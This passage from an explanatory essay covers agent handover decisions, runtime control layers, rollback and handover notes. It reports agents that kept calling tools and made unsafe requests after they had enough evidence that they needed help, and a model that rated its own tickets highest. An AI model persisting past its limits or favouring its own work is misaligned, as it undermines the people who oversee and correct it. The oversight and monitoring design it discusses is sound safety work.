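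An agent that could continue but might fail needs a rule for deciding. If $p$ is its chance of success, it should hand over when the expected cost of failure exceeds the cost of handing over:

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{failure}} > C_{\text{handover}} .$$

If a failure is 20 times as bad as a handover, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of failure is above 5%.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of $p$. An agent that puts its chance of success at 97% calculates an expected loss of $0.03 \times 20 = 0.6$ from proceeding, so it proceeds. If its true success rate is 70%, the expected loss is $0.3 \times 20 = 6$, compared with 1 for a handover. A small error near the threshold does little harm, since proceeding at 94% has an expected loss of 1.2, only 0.2 more than handing over. To avoid large errors, the operator should use a corrected forecast, and only for the kind of task on which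 it was checked.

The loss from a failure depends on how soon someone catches it. If a reviewer would catch a bad change before release, the loss might be 2 instead of 20, and the agent could proceed whenever its chance of success was above 50%. The rule also leaves out the chance that the person taking over will fail. If that person fails 2% of the time, with a loss of 20 each time, the expected loss from a handover rises to 1.4 and the threshold drops to 93%.

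Asking a question can have a lower expected loss than either proceeding or handing over. At a 90% chance of success, proceeding has an expected loss of 2 and handing over has a loss of 1. If asking adds a loss of 0.2 and the answer raises the chance of success to 97%, asking and then proceeding has an expected loss of 0.8.

This rule applies only to competence, so it can't justify crossing a permission boundary. Even if the Python agent with the administrator's password had a 99.9% chance of success, and so an expected cost of 0.02, the customer database would still be off limits. The software should check permission first and apply the rule only to permitted actions.

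### Giving the agent a way to hand over

An agent also needs a practical way to hand its task to a person. In runs that required outside help, Chen and colleagues found that agents had enough evidence of this after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs used up their 80-step budget. When the researchers added a handover tool with instructions, the agents made 17.5 further calls and 6.7% of the runs used up the budget. The share of runs with unsafe requests after the agents had enough evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

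The stop option in *ImpossibleBench* had a similar effect, but here the agents could already end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified. A dedicated handover tool may therefore help even when agents have another honest way to stop.

The tool also caused some premature handovers. In ten runs, agents gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

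A small Qwen model hardly used the tool, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor outside the model. When the run's records matched a pattern, such as a denied edit followed by a refused change of file permissions, the monitor reminded the model to review what it could still do. Handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5% on a new set of tasks. The researchers then repaired the environment after each handover and let the model continue, and the share of completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The success rate on tasks without a fault hardly changed.

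### Three layers of checks

In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues apply the idea of a certified domain to agents. They divide the checks among three layers, each of which guarantees what the next one assumes.

The user layer checks the plan against the instruction, the policies and the user's authority before the agent observes anything. The operational layer then compares current conditions with the certified domain and sets how much autonomy the agent has, which tools it may use, and how long it may run before the next check. The functional layer monitors execution and corrects or stops unsafe actions.

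The operational layer reports one of three states. If the state is "nominal", the agent may carry on. If it is "degraded", the agent switches to a restricted plan or a human takes over. The third state, MRC (minimal risk condition), triggers a response that engineers planned beforehand.

The running example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the operational layer blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to another room is dim, so the robot may use it only at a limited speed. In the third room, someone has moved the furniture, and the functional layer reports the obstacle upwards so the robot can get a new plan.

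The architecture suggests that the company with the Python agent should put its table of conditions in software outside the language model, which would check each action the model proposes before a tool carries it out. When the agent tries to widen the phone-number column, this software can block the change and switch the agent to read-only access, regardless of the model's confidence.

Bensalem and colleagues assume that permission must be certified before execution begins, that checking the domain requires observing current conditions, and that some hazards appear only during execution. They prove that, under these assumptions, a design with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks one of these requirements or hides the same three stages inside one component.

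The claim that every agent needs this structure depends on its assumptions, and the assumption about permission fits software less well than robots. Bensalem and colleagues justify it by saying physical actions are hard to undo, but a coding agent can work on a copy and throw it away. Permission may also depend on something the agent has to observe, such as the amount of a refund.

The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that the architecture makes agents safer. In its worked example, the probability that all three layers hold is $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$, but these inputs are illustrative. It lists estimating them from real runs as an open problem, and a new model would require new estimates.

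They present one of their formulas as a lower bound on safety, but it is an upper bound because it omits the cases where all three layers fail together. In the example it gives 0.830, while the exact formula gives 0.826 with the same inputs. The error doesn't affect the argument for separate layers, but anyone who used the formula would overstate the agent's safety.

### A minimal risk condition for software

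The paper doesn't describe what a minimal risk condition would be for an agent that works only with software. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes several parts of one. An interrupted agent should make no further changes, hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, report that it has paused, and wait for confirmation before resuming. On a shared system, it should also release anything that blocks other people's work and leave the data in a form that other programs can use.

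Suppose a company permits its agent to move a million customers' phone numbers from an old database column to a longer one, in ten batches of 100,000. The agent copies each number and then clears the old field. Halfway through the fifth batch, it discovers that a billing program still reads the old column every night at 2 a.m.

| Response | State it leaves | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
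| Halt at once | 450,000 numbers moved, with one batch half done | Every further change does damage | The billing program finds 450,000 empty fields, and other programs may be unable to update locked records |
| Roll back | All numbers in the old column again | The old values are recoverable and the rollback can finish before 2 a.m. | The agent overwrites recent edits or cuts off numbers too long for the old column |
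| Complete the current batch | 500,000 numbers moved, with no half-done batch | The batch is short and a half-done one is hard to repair | The billing program finds another 50,000 empty fields |

The company can make halting safer by running each batch as a transaction, which the database applies completely or not at all. Stopping in the fifth batch would then undo that batch but not the first four, which moved 400,000 numbers. The billing program would still find the fields they came from empty.

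In this case the agent should cancel the current batch, start no new one, and ask an engineer to postpone the billing program. If nobody answers by a set time, it should roll back early enough to finish before 2 a.m. It should leave any number that no longer fits in the old column for a person to handle. The company must have authorized and tested this rollback beforehand, because an agent that has just left its domain is poorly equipped to design one.

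*POLAR* (2026) defines a reversible action in the usual way, as one that some sequence of further actions can undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether the agent can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for the last kind. It also warns that undoing one agent's work is hard when other agents have since changed the same data. The order of undoing also matters, so *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) undoes dependent actions before the ones they depend on. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), few systems can do any of this, and rollback is the rarest capability.

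### Why stopping can do harm

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) proposes quitting as a safe way to fail when most of the available actions are risky. This works best before the agent has changed anything. Once it has, quitting leaves the system in whatever state it has reached, and other programs and people continue to act on that state.

An agent that stops partway through a task may not know what state it is leaving things in. Suppose it sends a payment request and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If it stops there, nobody knows whether the supplier has been paid. If it tries again without checking, it may pay the supplier twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a general danger of blind retries. The agent should first look up the payment in the provider's records. If it can't, it must say in its note that the outcome is unknown.

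### What a handover note must contain

The tickets in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had to name the obstacle, the evidence for it, the attempted remedies, the help needed and the condition for resuming. A half-finished migration needs a few more entries:

- **Obstacle and evidence:** the billing program reads the old column, with the file and line where the agent found this.
- **Changes so far:** batches one to four are complete, and the database has cancelled batch five.
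- **Checks:** the agent compared the number of records in both columns but did not test the billing program.
- **Anything still active:** scheduled jobs, locked records and temporary passwords.
- **Attempted remedies:** the agent asked the billing team to postpone tonight's run and has had no reply.
- **Decision needed, and by when:** someone has to postpone the billing run or approve a rollback before midnight.
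- **Way back:** the tested rollback script, how long it takes, and which numbers it can't restore.
- **Condition for resuming:** the billing program reads the new column.

The language model GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed 3,149 tickets from the experiment and judged that 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to act. Nearly all of them described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. In a migration, that could lead an engineer to rerun a finished batch. The model rated its own tickets highest, although it did not know which model had written each one. No person tried to continue the work from these tickets.

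### Whether the person is ready

The driver of a level 3 vehicle normally has at least ten seconds to take over. An engineer taking over from a software agent usually has longer, but may know nothing about the run except what is in the agent's note.

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. For agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, people were involved to some degree in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier used to identify human involvement sometimes detected it where there was none. People may therefore have followed the work least closely on the tasks that are hardest to take over.

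Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign that they are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that these users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Neither rate measures whether someone who takes over understands the state of the work.

A company could measure this directly by handing engineers half-finished tasks without warning and recording how long they take to make the first correct action. The handover rule should account for the result. If a poor note forces an engineer to spend hours reconstructing what happened, the penalty for a handover might rise from 1 to 4, and the agent could then proceed at any success rate above 80%. If nobody will read the note until Monday, the agent has to leave the system in a state that will stay safe all weekend.
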